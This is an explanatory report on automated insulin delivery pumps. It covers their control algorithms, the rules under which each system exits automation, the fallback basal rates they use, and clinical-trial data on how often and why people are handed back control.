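# What automated insulin delivery data show about handing control back from automation to people

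## How automated insulin delivery works

Automated insulin delivery (AID) is a treatment for diabetes in which a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm together adjust a person's insulin every few minutes. The algorithm runs for most of the day and night, but it sometimes stops, for example when the sensor loses its signal or the wearer switches the automation off. The pump then goes back to settings that the user or the clinic programmed in advance. Cars, aircraft and software agents can also hand safety-critical work back to people. Insulin pumps offer an unusually full record of what happens after such a handover, because they log glucose and doses around the clock and very large numbers of people wear them.

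Type 1 diabetes is an autoimmune disease that leaves the body almost unable to make insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. People who have it need insulin every day to survive, and the margin for error is narrow whether the dose is too high or too low. According to Insulet's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report of an American pump maker, high glucose (hyperglycaemia) can cause vomiting, dehydration and, over years, blindness and kidney disease, while low glucose (hypoglycaemia) can cause confusion, unconsciousness or death. The right dose changes with food, exercise, stress and illness, so treatment combines a continuous background supply, called basal insulin, with single doses, called boluses, usually taken for meals. People who inject use long-acting insulin for the basal supply and fast-acting insulin for boluses. A pump uses fast-acting insulin for both,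 so its wearer has no long-acting insulin in reserve if the flow stops.

### The parts and the control cycle

The sensor, or continuous glucose monitor, is a small device worn on the skin, with a tip in the fluid between the cells just beneath it. Glucose in that fluid lags behind glucose in the blood, especially when levels change fast. Sleeping on the sensor can squeeze the tissue around it and produce a false low reading. The pump holds a few days' insulin. In most pumps, the insulin flows through an infusion set, which is tubing that ends in a cannula, a small flexible tube under the skin. The user replaces the set every three to seven days. Insulet's Omnipod has no tubing. Its pump and cannula are in a disposable pod that sticks to the skin and lasts up to three days. *Automated insulin delivery*, a consensus report for the European and American diabetes associations (Sherr, Heinemann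 and colleagues, 2022), calls the infusion set the "Achilles heel" of these systems. A blocked cannula is hard to spot from the pump's records because the algorithm may keep raising the dose while little or no insulin reaches the body.

The algorithm runs on the pump, in the pod or on a phone. Royston, Hovorka and Boughton (2025), in *Closed-loop therapy*, put the interval between its adjustments at 5 to 10 minutes across the approved systems. In Omnipod 5, which works on a five-minute cycle, the sequence runs like this:

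1. The sensor sends a glucose reading to the pod by Bluetooth.
2. The algorithm forecasts glucose over the next 60 minutes.
3. It computes how much insulin would keep the forecast close to the target.
4. The pod delivers that amount as a very small dose, or delivers nothing.
5. Five minutes later a new reading arrives, which corrects the forecast, and the cycle begins again.

That makes 288 rounds a day. A person who injects might make a handful of dosing decisions in the same time.

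Makers differ in how they do the arithmetic. Omnipod 5 and CamAPS FX, a phone app from Cambridge, use model predictive control: a mathematical model of the user's glucose predicts what each possible dose would do, and the algorithm picks the dose with the smallest gap between prediction and target. The MiniMed pumps, which Medtronic developed, use a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a method common in industrial machinery. Boughton and Hovorka (2021), in *New closed-loop insulin systems*, describe its three terms, which amount to a simple sum:

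insulin rate = a × (glucose − target) + b × (accumulated gap over time) + c × (speed of change)

The constants a, b and c set the weight of each term. If glucose stays slightly above target for hours, the second term grows and raises the dose. If glucose climbs steeply, the third term raises the dose before glucose is far above target. The MiniMed version adds "insulin feedback", which reduces delivery while earlier doses are still acting.

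All of these methods are limited by how slowly insulin acts under the skin. Fast-acting insulin starts to work after 10 to 15 minutes, peaks at 40 to 60 minutes and can last four to six hours, according to *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (Templer, 2022). The main commercial systems deliver only insulin and cannot remove a dose once it is given, so when there is too much in the body, the algorithm can only pause delivery, and the wearer has to eat or drink something sweet. The delay also matters at handback, when an automated system returns a task to a person. The algorithm's doses from the previous several hours are still active, and a correction that ignores them may send glucose too low.

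### What the user still does

Nearly all current systems are hybrid closed loops, in which the algorithm handles insulin between meals and overnight while the user still doses for food. The user estimates the carbohydrate in a meal, enters it, and confirms a bolus, ideally some minutes before eating because of the delay just described. If the user forgets the bolus and glucose climbs, the algorithm adds insulin by itself, and taking a full meal dose on top of that can cause low glucose. Royston and colleagues cite evidence that up to half of adolescents skip or delay doses for meals or snacks.

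Even in automated mode, the state in which the algorithm sets insulin delivery, users also have to maintain the system and be ready to take over from it. They change sensors and infusion sets, keep the pump charged and filled, tell the system about exercise in advance, and respond to alarms. When glucose stays high, they have to work out why, which may mean testing for ketones, the acids that build up when insulin runs short, and replacing an infusion set that looks undamaged from the outside. Sherr and colleagues also want every user to have the knowledge and supplies to go back to ordinary pump therapy or injections: syringes or pens, a vial of insulin, a glucose meter, ketone strips, spare infusion sets, and long-acting insulin that has not expired.

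Makers are trying to remove the need to announce meals. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, discusses a 24-adult feasibility trial of Vivera, a MiniMed algorithm that makes meal announcements optional. A larger US study meant to support its approval is under way. Vivera may not make handbacks easier, because a user who no longer counts carbohydrates at every meal would still have to do so whenever the algorithm was off.

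### How researchers measure the results

Time in range is the share of sensor readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L). The usual goal is 70% or more, which is about 17 hours a day. Sherr and colleagues consider a gain of five percentage points, or 72 minutes a day, clinically meaningful. Time below range is the share of readings under 70 mg/dL. Even small increases matter, because one point is about 14 minutes a day of low glucose.

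Time in range is calculated from the same sensor readings that guide the algorithm. When the sensor drops out, automation and measurement both stop, so time in range may leave out the period right after the failure, when the effect of handback would show.

HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months. It does not depend on the sensor, and decades of evidence link it to damage in the small blood vessels. A common treatment target is below 7%, which only about a quarter of people with type 1 diabetes in the United States and Europe reach without significant lows, according to Royston and colleagues. Because HbA1c is an average, a person who alternates between highs and lows can have the same result as someone whose glucose is steady, and one bad night after a pump failure will hardly change it.

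The two remaining measures count emergencies. Severe hypoglycaemia is glucose so low that the person needs someone else's help. Diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA) is a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood caused by too little insulin. Because a pump holds only fast-acting insulin, a blocked cannula can begin to cause DKA within hours. Both emergencies are uncommon enough that researchers count them per 100 person-years (equivalent to 100 people followed for a year), and small studies can miss them. In the study that tested the first commercial system, 124 people used it for three months with no case of either. That is 31 person-years, so the true rate of each could still be nearly 10 per 100 person-years, by the standard statistical rule of thumb for zero events (three divided by the time observed).

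### The main systems

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first commercial hybrid system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in September 2016. Much of the early evidence on interrupted automation comes from this device, which had a fixed glucose target, needed roughly four to six finger-prick tests a day to calibrate its sensor, and required a lot of attention to stay in automated mode. Its successor, the 780G, has a lower default target and gives correction boluses automatically. With a newer sensor, it needs no routine calibration. Findings about the 670G may therefore reflect its sensor and alarms, and may not apply to later systems.

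| System | Maker | How it works | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 670G | Medtronic | PID controller, fixed target of 120 mg/dL | Superseded by the 780G |
| MiniMed 780G | MiniMed (formerly under Medtronic's name) | PID controller, target of 100 or 120 mg/dL, automatic correction boluses | Current |
| Control-IQ | Tandem Diabetes Care | Forecast-based, aims for a range of 112.5 to 160 mg/dL, relies on programmed basal rates | Current as Control-IQ+, launched in 2025 |
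| Omnipod 5 | Insulet | Model predictive control inside a tubeless pod | Current, on sale in 19 countries |
| CamAPS FX | CamDiab | Model predictive control in a phone app, target adjustable from 80 to 200 mg/dL | Current |
| iLet | Beta Bionics | User announces a meal as one of three sizes and counts no carbohydrate | Current, United States |
| Loop | Open-source community | Phone app that users build themselves and pair with a pump and sensor | In use without regulatory approval |

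Medtronic's diabetes business listed on the Nasdaq in March 2026 as MiniMed Group (Kurup, 2026, *MiniMed Closes FY26 On A Strong Note, Eyes Long-Term Growth*), so it appears as Medtronic in older studies and MiniMed in newer ones. Its app-controlled pump, the MiniMed Flex, went on sale in the United States in June 2026, according to MiniMed (2026). Tidepool Loop is an FDA-authorised version of Loop. Europe also has Diabeloop's DBLG1 system.

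The makers publish how many customers they have, but not how many use automated mode. MiniMed (2026) reported about 659,000 pump users worldwide in April 2026. Insulet's *2025 Sustainability Report* (2026) gives more than 600,000 customers for all Omnipod products, and Tandem Diabetes Care's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives nearly 500,000. The total is close to 1.8 million, but it includes people with older pumps and people who wear no sensor. MiniMed's "CGM attachment rate", apparently the share of its pump users who also take its sensors, was 68% in early 2026. Between one million and 1.8 million AID users across the three companies seems a fair estimate. Insulet told investors in February 2026 that AID had reached 40% of the US type 1 market. If two million Americans have type 1 diabetes, as Tandem estimates, that would be about 800,000 people. AID users are not a cross-section of everyone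 with type 1 diabetes. Among children and young people in England, uptake differs by region, age, ethnicity and deprivation, according to *Artificial pancreas transforming lives of thousands of children and young people* from NICE, which issues the health service's treatment guidance.

### Exit, partial automation and discontinuation

Studies of what happens "without automation" look at three different situations, and their results are easy to confuse.

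An exit is any switch from automated mode to manual mode, in which the pump follows settings programmed in advance. The user can start an exit, and so can the device, for instance when sensor data go missing. Manual mode can last minutes or most of a day before automation resumes. The person often has no warning of the exit and may be asleep. The pump's fallback state is what it does by itself during this time, and it differs between systems.

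With partial automation, the device automates only some of the insulin dosing. The most common form is predictive low-glucose suspend, in which the pump pauses insulin when the algorithm forecasts a low, for example within the next 30 minutes, and otherwise leaves dosing to the user. Medtronic sold it from 2015 in the MiniMed 640G, before any hybrid system reached the market, and Tandem offered it as Basal-IQ. It guards against lows but not highs. A trial that moves people from a hybrid system to predictive suspend removes only some of the automation, so it probably understates the effect of a full switch to manual mode.

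Discontinuation means permanently giving up automated mode. In one observational study of the 670G, a third of users stopped using automated mode within a year. Unlike most exits from automated mode, discontinuation is the user's choice, and the user can prepare for it with a clinic. It also changes who remains in the data, because the people who found the system hardest to live with are the most likely to stop.

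The usual summary figure, time in automated mode, can hide the difference between exits and discontinuation. For example, a group of 100 people would average 75% if everyone spent six hours a day in manual mode, with a handback to manage daily. The group would also average 75% if 75 people never left automated mode and 25 had abandoned it months ago, but then it would have had no handbacks last week. Distinguishing the two cases requires a count of exits per person or the spread of individual values.

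## When the devices stop automating and what they leave in place

A count of exits from automation means little without knowing what makes each device exit and what it does afterwards. User guides, manufacturers' support pages and regulators' summaries are good evidence of both, because they describe how a device should behave in each condition. They don't show how often a condition arises or how people respond to an alarm, and a software update can change how the device behaves.

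US regulation leaves most of the fallback design to the makers. Innolitics' web page *SmartAdjust technology* reproduces the FDA's 2022 decision summary for Omnipod 5 and the rule that governs the device. Makers must show that "safe therapy" continues when the connected devices lose contact, but the rule doesn't prescribe a fallback state. The controller must also store alarms, the user's acknowledgements and lost connections, which helps explain why researchers have detailed logs to study.

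### The exit rules of the MiniMed 670G

The Medtronic 670G pump left automated mode when the sensor read above 300 mg/dL for one hour or above 250 mg/dL for three hours. *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart in the Medtronic 670G* (Ozer, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) compared the two insulins in 37 adults and found that this prolonged high glucose was the most common identifiable cause of exits from automated mode.

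The algorithm could also adjust the basal rate only between a minimum and a maximum, and it recalculated the maximum every 24 hours from the user's total daily dose. After four hours at the maximum, or two and a half hours at the minimum, the pump stopped responding to the sensor and delivered what Medtronic called "safe basal", a constant rate based on the user's delivery history. According to Medtronic's support page *Safe Basal*, the user then had 90 minutes to enter a finger-prick reading. Otherwise, the pump went into manual mode.

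Suppose a user underestimated the carbohydrate in dinner and glucose settled at 230 mg/dL, too low for the high-glucose rule to apply. If the algorithm reached its maximum at 8 p.m., safe basal would begin at midnight and manual mode at 1:30 a.m., unless the user woke to the alert and did a finger-prick test. The same sequence took four hours at the minimum limit. The alert was on by default, but users could switch it off.

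The system also switched to safe basal when sensor readings stopped for more than five minutes, when the sensor appeared to be reading too low, or when a finger-prick result differed from the sensor's by 35% or more. Each sensor change led to up to 90 minutes of safe basal.

Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025) gives the clearest reasoning for time limits like these in its coverage of a similar alarm. If hours of maximum delivery have barely changed the glucose reading, the sensor or the insulin supply may be faulty. A sensor that reads too high can lead the algorithm to overdose the user, and a blocked or detached cannula keeps insulin from reaching the user. A sensor that reads too low can keep insulin paused while true glucose rises, and a long enough pause can lead to ketoacidosis. The algorithm cannot rule out a sensor fault from that sensor's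 own readings, so someone has to take an independent measurement. A finger-prick test will reveal a faulty sensor but not a blocked cannula, because glucose really is high in that case, so Insulet also tells users to inspect the pod and test for ketones.

But a long high may simply mean that the user needs more insulin, perhaps because of a missed meal dose or an infection, while the sensor and cannula are both working. An exit then makes matters worse. If the algorithm was delivering 2 units an hour and the preset basal rate is 0.8, the background supply falls by 60% at the exit, with glucose still above 250 mg/dL and earlier doses still acting. The 670G could therefore hand over control when glucose was hardest to manage, and it used the same exit rule whether the cause was a faulty part or a large dinner.

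Manual mode on this pump could also lack protection against lows. According to Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode*, a user who wanted predictive low-glucose suspend, which pauses insulin before a low, had to turn it on from a settings screen after the exit. Someone who slept through the exit could be left with no automation at all.

### How later systems respond

Medtronic's *Exiting SmartGuard Auto Mode* shows that the 770G, an intermediate model, kept the high-glucose exit. The 780G has no such exit, and its time limits are longer. It can deliver at its maximum for seven hours, or at its minimum for three to six, before it alerts the user to enter a finger-prick reading. If the user does nothing, the pump delivers a fixed rate based on its delivery history for up to four hours, while the home screen counts down to manual mode. In the dinner example, a 780G would keep adjusting insulin until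 3 a.m. and reach manual mode at 7 a.m., five and a half hours later than the 670G. A finger-prick reading above 250 mg/dL triggers a warning to check the infusion set and ketones, but automation continues.

The 780G's alerts are also hard to sleep through, because they start as a beep or a vibration and become a siren if the user has not cleared them within ten minutes. Loss of sensor data starts the same four-hour period, which is meant to be long enough for a new sensor to warm up. After an exit, the user has to enter a new finger-prick reading before automation can resume.

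After 20 minutes without a sensor reading, Omnipod 5 enters a separate state that Insulet calls "Automated: Limited". Every five minutes, the pod compares the preset basal rate for that time of day with the adaptive rate, a baseline the algorithm derives from the user's recent total daily insulin, and delivers the lower of the two. If the algorithm had paused insulin before the connection dropped, the pause continues until it has lasted an hour. The app displays "Limited" from the start, but the alarm for missing readings sounds only after an hour without them. It repeats every 15 minutes until the user acknowledges it, then every hour until readings return. Full automation then resumes without any action from the user.

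Omnipod 5 used to require users to leave automated mode during long highs and lows. When the algorithm had paused insulin or delivered its maximum for too long, an alarm sounded, and the user had to check their glucose with a meter and then switch to manual mode for at least five minutes. Insulet describes the switch as a way to confirm that the user knew about the problem. The user also had to switch back by hand, so anyone who fell asleep or forgot would have stayed in manual mode.

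In December 2025, FDA (2025) cleared an update that removes this step. Pods with the new software instead sound a "Check blood glucose" alarm, and the user checks with a meter and taps OK. After a long pause in insulin, the pod stays in the limited state until the user taps OK. Insulet's guide is inconsistent about long periods of high glucose. In its general description, the pod also enters the limited state then, but its instructions for the high-glucose alarm don't mention this. If the pod does enter the limited state and the user sleeps through the alarm, the pod would cut insulin while glucose was high.

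The clearance rested on software testing and a simulated trial, which compared a new 100 mg/dL glucose target, part of the same update, with real-world results at 110 mg/dL. The FDA's summary includes no study of what people do when the new alarm sounds. Tapping OK is quicker than spending five minutes in manual mode, but easier to do without checking anything. Patient Care Online's *FDA Clears Omnipod 5 Algorithm Updates, Adding 100 mg/dL Target Glucose Option* reported that the changes addressed users' two most frequent requests, and that Insulet planned a US release in the first half of 2026. BriefGlance's *Insulet Enhances Omnipod 5 Algorithm, Expands Sensor Compatibility*, a brief news summary, reports that the release has since begun. Pods with older software keep the old alarm.

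Control-IQ has a simpler fallback. According to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Using Personal Profiles with Control-IQ Technology*, it continues for up to 20 minutes without the sensor. The pump then delivers the preset basal rate, capped at 3 units an hour, until the connection returns. CamAPS FX also returns to manual mode when it has no reliable sensor data, according to *Top 10 tips on how to use the YPSO CamAPS FX system*, written for patients by Frimley Health, an English hospital trust. Some exits from automated mode in CamAPS FX are deliberate. In a factsheet on illness, mylife, a brand that pairs the app with the YpsoPump, advises users with raised ketones to restart automated mode only once the level is below 0.6 mmol/L.

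| System | Trigger and warning | Fallback state |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 670G | Above 300 mg/dL for 1 hour or 250 for 3 hours: alarm and exit. At maximum delivery for 4 hours or minimum for 2.5, or missing or doubtful sensor data: alert | After high glucose, preset basal rate. Otherwise safe basal for up to 90 minutes, then preset basal rate |
| MiniMed 780G | At maximum delivery for 7 hours or minimum for 3 to 6, or missing or doubtful sensor data: alert that can become a siren, and a countdown | Fixed rate from delivery history for up to 4 hours, then preset basal rate |
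| Omnipod 5 | No sensor data for 20 minutes: "Limited" on screen, alarm after 1 hour. Long pause or long maximum delivery: repeating alarm | Lower of preset and adaptive rates when data are missing. Older pods require at least 5 minutes in manual mode after a long pause or long maximum delivery |
| Control-IQ | No sensor data for 20 minutes: out-of-range alert | Preset basal rate, capped at 3 units an hour |
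| CamAPS FX | No reliable sensor data, or the user stops automated mode | Preset basal rate |

Exit counts may therefore differ between systems more because of the makers' definitions than because of how often people lost automation. Medtronic defined safe basal as part of automated mode, and Insulet defines its limited state the same way. With a faulty sensor, an Omnipod 5 user can go a whole night without any adjustment for glucose and record no exit. A Control-IQ user with the same fault would spend that night on the preset basal rate. Even a low exit count can leave out many hours of fixed delivery.

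### The preset basal rate

Except in Omnipod 5's limited state, a pump whose automation is interrupted for long enough returns to its preset basal rate, which can vary by time of day. Gasca Garcia, Thabit and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* that this rate is traditionally set with fasting tests at different times of day, each lasting 6 to 12 hours. In practice, clinicians more often adjust it from sensor or finger-prick readings, and it may then stay the same for months until the next visit. This delay is a particular problem for children and adolescents, whose insulin needs change quickly.

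Their own data suggest that preset rates are often some way off even when people depend on them. They analysed about 45 days of records from each of 12 adults using older pumps with no automated mode, and removed the periods around likely meals. With the right basal rate, glucose would have stayed level in the remaining hours, but it moved in 286 of the 288 hourly slots. That count overstates the problem because any movement at all was treated as an error. The size of the movements is more useful, and the typical change over an hour ranged from a fall of about 25 mg/dL to a rise of 46. These people saw the effects of their preset rates every day, so a rate that has had no effect for months could easily be further off.

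The preset rate affects insulin delivery during automation in some systems but not in others. Control-IQ uses it as a starting point. According to a Cambridge University Hospitals guide for patients, the pump delivers the preset rate unchanged when it predicts that glucose will be within its target range, and otherwise raises or lowers it. A wrong rate therefore has some effect on ordinary days, which gives the user or clinic a chance to notice it, though the algorithm will hide part of the error.

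In CamAPS FX, the preset rate has no effect while automated mode is on. Another guide from the same hospital, Cambridge University Hospitals' *Some Basics on how the Algorithm works*, still tells pregnant users to keep the rate up to date in case automated mode stops, for example while a new sensor warms up. If nobody checks the rate, it can become out of date as the user's needs change, even over a year of excellent glucose, and the error will appear only when automation stops.

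The 780G has the same weakness because its manual mode rates do not affect automated delivery, according to MiniMed's *SmartGuard technology*. Omnipod 5 has it too after the first pod, when the algorithm switches from an estimate based on the preset rate to recorded insulin totals. *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2024 review, notes that clinicians still adjust Omnipod 5's basal rates throughout pregnancy so that they match current needs if automation stops. Frequent appointments make this easier to remember during pregnancy than in an uneventful year.

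An illustrative night, with invented numbers, shows the size of the problem. A CamAPS FX user has a preset rate of 0.8 units an hour. Needs have risen since the clinic set it, and the algorithm now averages 1.3 units an hour overnight. The sensor fails at 2 a.m. and the user sleeps until 7 a.m. If the pump goes straight to the preset rate, the shortfall is:

(1.3 − 0.8) units an hour × 5 hours = 2.5 units

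If one unit lowers this person's glucose by 40 mg/dL, the missing insulin would leave it about 100 mg/dL higher. Part of the rise would come after 7 a.m., because insulin acts slowly. A person who was at 130 mg/dL when the sensor failed would probably wake up with high glucose that was still rising. This is much less dangerous than a blocked cannula, because the pump has delivered some insulin all night. Finding out how often such nights end in harm would require incident reports.

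The same night would go a little differently on other systems. A 780G with a history-based rate of 1.0 unit an hour would deliver that rate until 6 a.m. and the preset rate for the last hour, and would end up 1.7 units short. A 670G with the same safe basal rate would be 2.2 units short, because its safe basal lasted only 90 minutes. Omnipod 5 would be about 2.3 units short if its adaptive rate were above 0.8 units an hour, but its alarm would sound at around 3 a.m., and a user who woke could limit the shortfall.

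Reversing the two rates is more dangerous. If the preset rate is 1.3 units an hour and the user now needs only 0.8, the pump delivers 2.5 units too many by 7 a.m. On the same assumption, that is enough to take a sleeping person from 130 mg/dL to a severe low. The low-glucose alarm would not sound, because it depends on the sensor that has failed.

Most safeguards in the fallback states protect against a preset rate that is too high. Omnipod 5's limited state uses the lower of two rates, Control-IQ caps the preset rate, and the 780G warns the user when the preset schedule would deliver much more insulin than usual. None of these helps when the preset rate is too low.

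Insulin needs fall sharply after delivery, so a preset rate that was suitable before the birth can become too high within hours. East Kent Hospitals' *Managing pregnancy on mylife loop* recommends a reduced schedule for CamAPS FX users in case the system reverts to manual mode, either the pre-pregnancy rate or a flat rate equal to 25% of the total daily dose at the end of pregnancy. For a woman who was taking 80 units a day, the flat rate would be 20 units a day, or about 0.8 units an hour.

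## Clinical trials: time in automated mode and number of exits

In several trials that counted exits from automated mode, people on the 670G averaged two to eight a week, depending on the trial and how long they had used the pump, while people on the 780G averaged about 1.2. This difference fits the pumps' exit rules, under which the 670G would be expected to exit often, mainly because of prolonged high glucose, and the 780G much less often, mainly because of its sensor.

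### The 670G

Trials of the 670G, an earlier-generation system, are now useful mainly as a record of frequent handbacks. Medtronic's pivotal trials, the studies a maker submits for approval, had no control group. Participants used the pump in manual mode for two weeks, then had automated mode available for three months. In one trial, median time in automated mode was 75.8% for the 30 adolescents and 88.0% for the 94 adults. Forlenza, Pinhas-Hamiel and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children 7–13 Years of Age*, report the equivalent trial in 105 children, whose median was 80.6%, or 19.3 hours a day. They think the children did better than the adolescents because the protocol required parents or guardians to take part.

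The children averaged 5.8 exits a week, most of them after prolonged high glucose, a failed sensor check or a missed calibration. The median time outside automated mode was about 33 hours a week, or five to six hours per exit. The estimate of hours per exit is rough because it combines a median with a mean and because the children had no sensor data for about 9% of the time.

Exits became less frequent with practice. Petrovski, Al Khalaf and colleagues (2020), in *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, followed 30 children and adolescents in Qatar who moved from injections to the 670G. Families attended five two-hour training sessions, and the clinic saw or phoned them six times over the next 12 weeks. Exits fell from 8.4 a week in the first two weeks to 4.2 in the third month. Exits for missed calibrations fell from 3.3 to 1.3 a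 week, those for high glucose from 2.8 to 1.2, and those after long spells at maximum delivery from 1.1 to 0.5. Exits for all other causes stayed at 1.2 a week.

Learning explains some of this, but the pump settings also changed. The typical meal setting went from one unit of insulin for every 15 grams of carbohydrate to one for every 12, or a quarter more insulin for the same meal. That probably prevented some of the long periods of high glucose that caused exits. *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents with type 1 diabetes*, a longer study from Qatar, found 85.6% use of automated mode after a year and no dropouts. Its researchers credit the way they selected and trained patients, but could not tell how much each contributed.

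Ozer and colleagues compared two mealtime insulins in adults already using the 670G, and they give a fuller breakdown of causes. Their table shows a total of 1,194 exits across both insulins. Prolonged high glucose caused 359 of them (30%), long spells at maximum delivery 194 (16%), and long spells at minimum delivery 144 (12%). Users switched automation off themselves 171 times (14%) and suspended the pump nine times. The remaining 317 exits (27%) had no identifiable cause. High glucose caused 142 exits with the faster-acting insulin and 217 with the standard one, which suggests that slow absorption after meals caused many of them. They report no statistical test of that difference, and a few people with many exits could have produced it.

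These adults had agreed to stay in automated mode at least 80% of the time, but did so only 68% to 69% of the time. They had between 2.3 and 3.2 exits a week, depending on whether the table covers all 14 weeks of treatment or only the ten in the main analysis. That is about half the children's rate, yet the adults spent more of their time outside automated mode (31% against 19%), roughly 16 to 23 hours per exit. Exit counts are hard to interpret without time in automated mode, because an adult who leaves automation off until the next day adds one exit, while a child whose parents restore it within the hour may add several in a week.

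A recent randomised trial of this generation reports time in automated mode but not the number of exits. Jendle, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, assigned 252 people either to continue injections for six months or to use the 670G or the 770G, which has the same algorithm. Among people on the pumps, those who started with an HbA1c above 8% had the most to gain from automation but spent less time in automated mode, 77.6% compared with 85.3% for those who started lower. The high-glucose exit rule would produce this difference, but so would missed calibrations or less frequent sensor wear.

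### The 780G

Carlson, Sherr and colleagues (2022), in *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System Pivotal Trial*, tested the 780G algorithm in 39 adolescents and 118 adults. The trial was again single-arm, with about two weeks of run-in and three months of full automation. Participants averaged 94.9% of the time in automated mode and 1.2 exits a week (1.6 for adolescents and 1.1 for adults). The most common causes of exits were users switching automation off (0.3 a week), missed calibrations (0.3) and expired sensors (0.2).

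The pump logs the missed calibrations and expired sensors as a "Timeout from Safe Basal", meaning the user did not fix the problem before the safe basal period ran out. Because Medtronic counts safe basal as automated mode, the figure of 1.2 a week excludes every interruption that users fixed in time.

About a quarter of the exits happened overnight, which the trial defined as midnight to 6 a.m. That is a quarter of the day, so exits were about as frequent per hour at night as in the daytime. The average participant had a night-time exit about once every three weeks. Sensors expire and time limits run out at any hour, and a sleeping user is less likely to respond in time.

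People using the 780G had to take over from automation less often than people using the 670G, but apparently for at least as long each time. Participants on the 780G spent about 8.6 hours a week outside automated mode, or roughly seven hours per exit, compared with five to six hours for the children on the 670G.

A randomised trial in New Zealand found almost the same exit rate among people who had never used automated delivery. *Improved Glycemic Outcomes With Medtronic MiniMed Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Delivery* describes its crossover design, in which each participant spent four weeks on the newer algorithm and four on predictive low-glucose suspend. According to a 2020 conference report in The Hospitalist, the 60 participants spent 96% of the time in automated mode and had 1.2 exits a week. A low exit rate evidently doesn't require long experience with the older pump.

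In the same report, Timothy Bailey, the physician who moderated the conference session, said regulators originally saw exits as a safety feature because they regarded the existing standard of care as safe. They later recognised that hybrid systems are generally safer than manual treatment, and allowed the new pump to have fewer rules. A handback protects the user only if the fallback is safer than letting the automation continue. Medtronic had tried looser rules before the 780G. *Performance of medtronic hybrid closed-loop iterations* (De Bock, Dart and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised trial in adolescents of an intermediate version with looser rules for staying in automated mode.

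### FLAIR, the direct comparison

The pivotal trials enrolled different people in different years, so part of the gap between 5.8 and 1.2 exits could reflect differences between the participants. The FLAIR trial (Fuzzy Logic Automated Insulin Regulation) avoided this problem by testing both algorithms in the same people. According to Cai's *Study Compares MiniMed 780G and MiniMed 670G Algorithms*, 113 people aged 14 to 29 at seven centres in the United States, Europe and Israel used each algorithm for three months, in random order, with the same model of pump and sensor.

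FLAIR also recruited more widely than the pivotal trials. McDermid (2020) reports in *FLAIR* that 20% of participants had been injecting insulin, 38% had not been using a continuous glucose monitor, and only 13% already used the 670G. Average time in range rose from 57% at baseline to 63% with the 670G and 67% with the newer algorithm, a difference between the two systems of about an hour a day. Time below 54 mg/dL stayed close to 0.5% throughout. According to The Hospitalist, one participant using the newer algorithm had a severe low after taking extra insulin manually.

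FLAIR's primary outcomes were glucose measures, so the trial is weaker evidence on exits. Boughton and Hovorka note that the newer system produced fewer alerts, which is consistent with the pivotal trials. FLAIR cannot show how much of the extra hour in range came from staying in automated mode, because the newer algorithm differs in other ways. For example, it gives automatic correction boluses, which made up 36% of all bolus insulin. In individual records from the trial, these corrections kept glucose within target after a user had skipped a meal dose. On the 670G, the same missed dose could have caused an exit. Automatic corrections therefore improve glucose directly and also remove one of the main reasons for a handback. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 systematic review, cites FLAIR as evidence that the generation of the algorithm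 matters in itself. That is a fair reading if "generation" covers the corrections, the lower glucose target and the exit rules together.

### How the causes changed

The trials label exits differently, but most causes fit into four groups:

- Sensor upkeep: missed calibrations, expired sensors and failed sensor checks.
- Glucose extremes: prolonged highs and long spells at the maximum or minimum delivery limit.
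- Lost connection: missing signals from a sensor that is otherwise working.
- User choice: switching automation off or suspending the pump.

| | 670G, children and adolescents, third month | 670G, adults | 780G, adolescents and adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Petrovski and colleagues | Ozer and colleagues | Carlson and colleagues |
| Exits | 4.2 a week | 1,194 in total | 1.2 a week |
| Sensor upkeep | 31% | Not listed | 42% |
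| Glucose extremes | 40% | 58% | Not among the three leading causes |
| Lost connection | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| User choice | Not listed | 15% | 25% |
| Other or unidentified | 29% | 27% | 33% |

Glucose extremes caused the largest group of exits in both 670G trials but were not among the leading causes on the 780G. They probably still caused some exits, since the newer pump also has time limits at maximum and minimum delivery. User choice accounted for a larger share of exits on the 780G, but its frequency hardly changed. The adults on the 670G ended automated mode themselves about 0.3 to 0.5 times a week, compared with 0.3 times on the 780G. In everyday use, people may already start more exits than the pump does. In *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System*, an analysis of data from 4,120 users, people started 0.5 exits a week and the pump started 0.4.

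The 780G trial used a sensor that needed calibrating, and the newer sensor should remove most of the exits caused by missed calibrations. None of the three trial reports lists lost connections separately, so exits caused by them are probably among those left unexplained or logged by the pump as sensor problems.

The groups also overlap. A missed calibration is a sensor problem that the user could have prevented, and someone who switches automation off may be planning to exercise or tired of the alarms. Carlson and colleagues note that users who gave up the 670G cited frequent calibration requests and exits among their reasons.

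### Selection, supervision and follow-up

Trial volunteers were safer than average when automation stopped. The 780G trial required at least six months' experience with a pump and a caregiver in the same building at night. It excluded anyone who had been in hospital for uncontrolled diabetes or had had ketoacidosis in the previous six months, and anyone who could not feel low glucose coming on. An unnoticed exit overnight would be most dangerous for these people. The children in the 670G trial had an adult with them overnight and spent six days in a hotel or similar setting with study staff. People used automation far less outside trials. Duffus, Al Ta'ani and colleagues (2020) found that 96 young clinic patients on the 670G spent a median of 38.5% of their time in automated mode, about half the figure in the pivotal trials.

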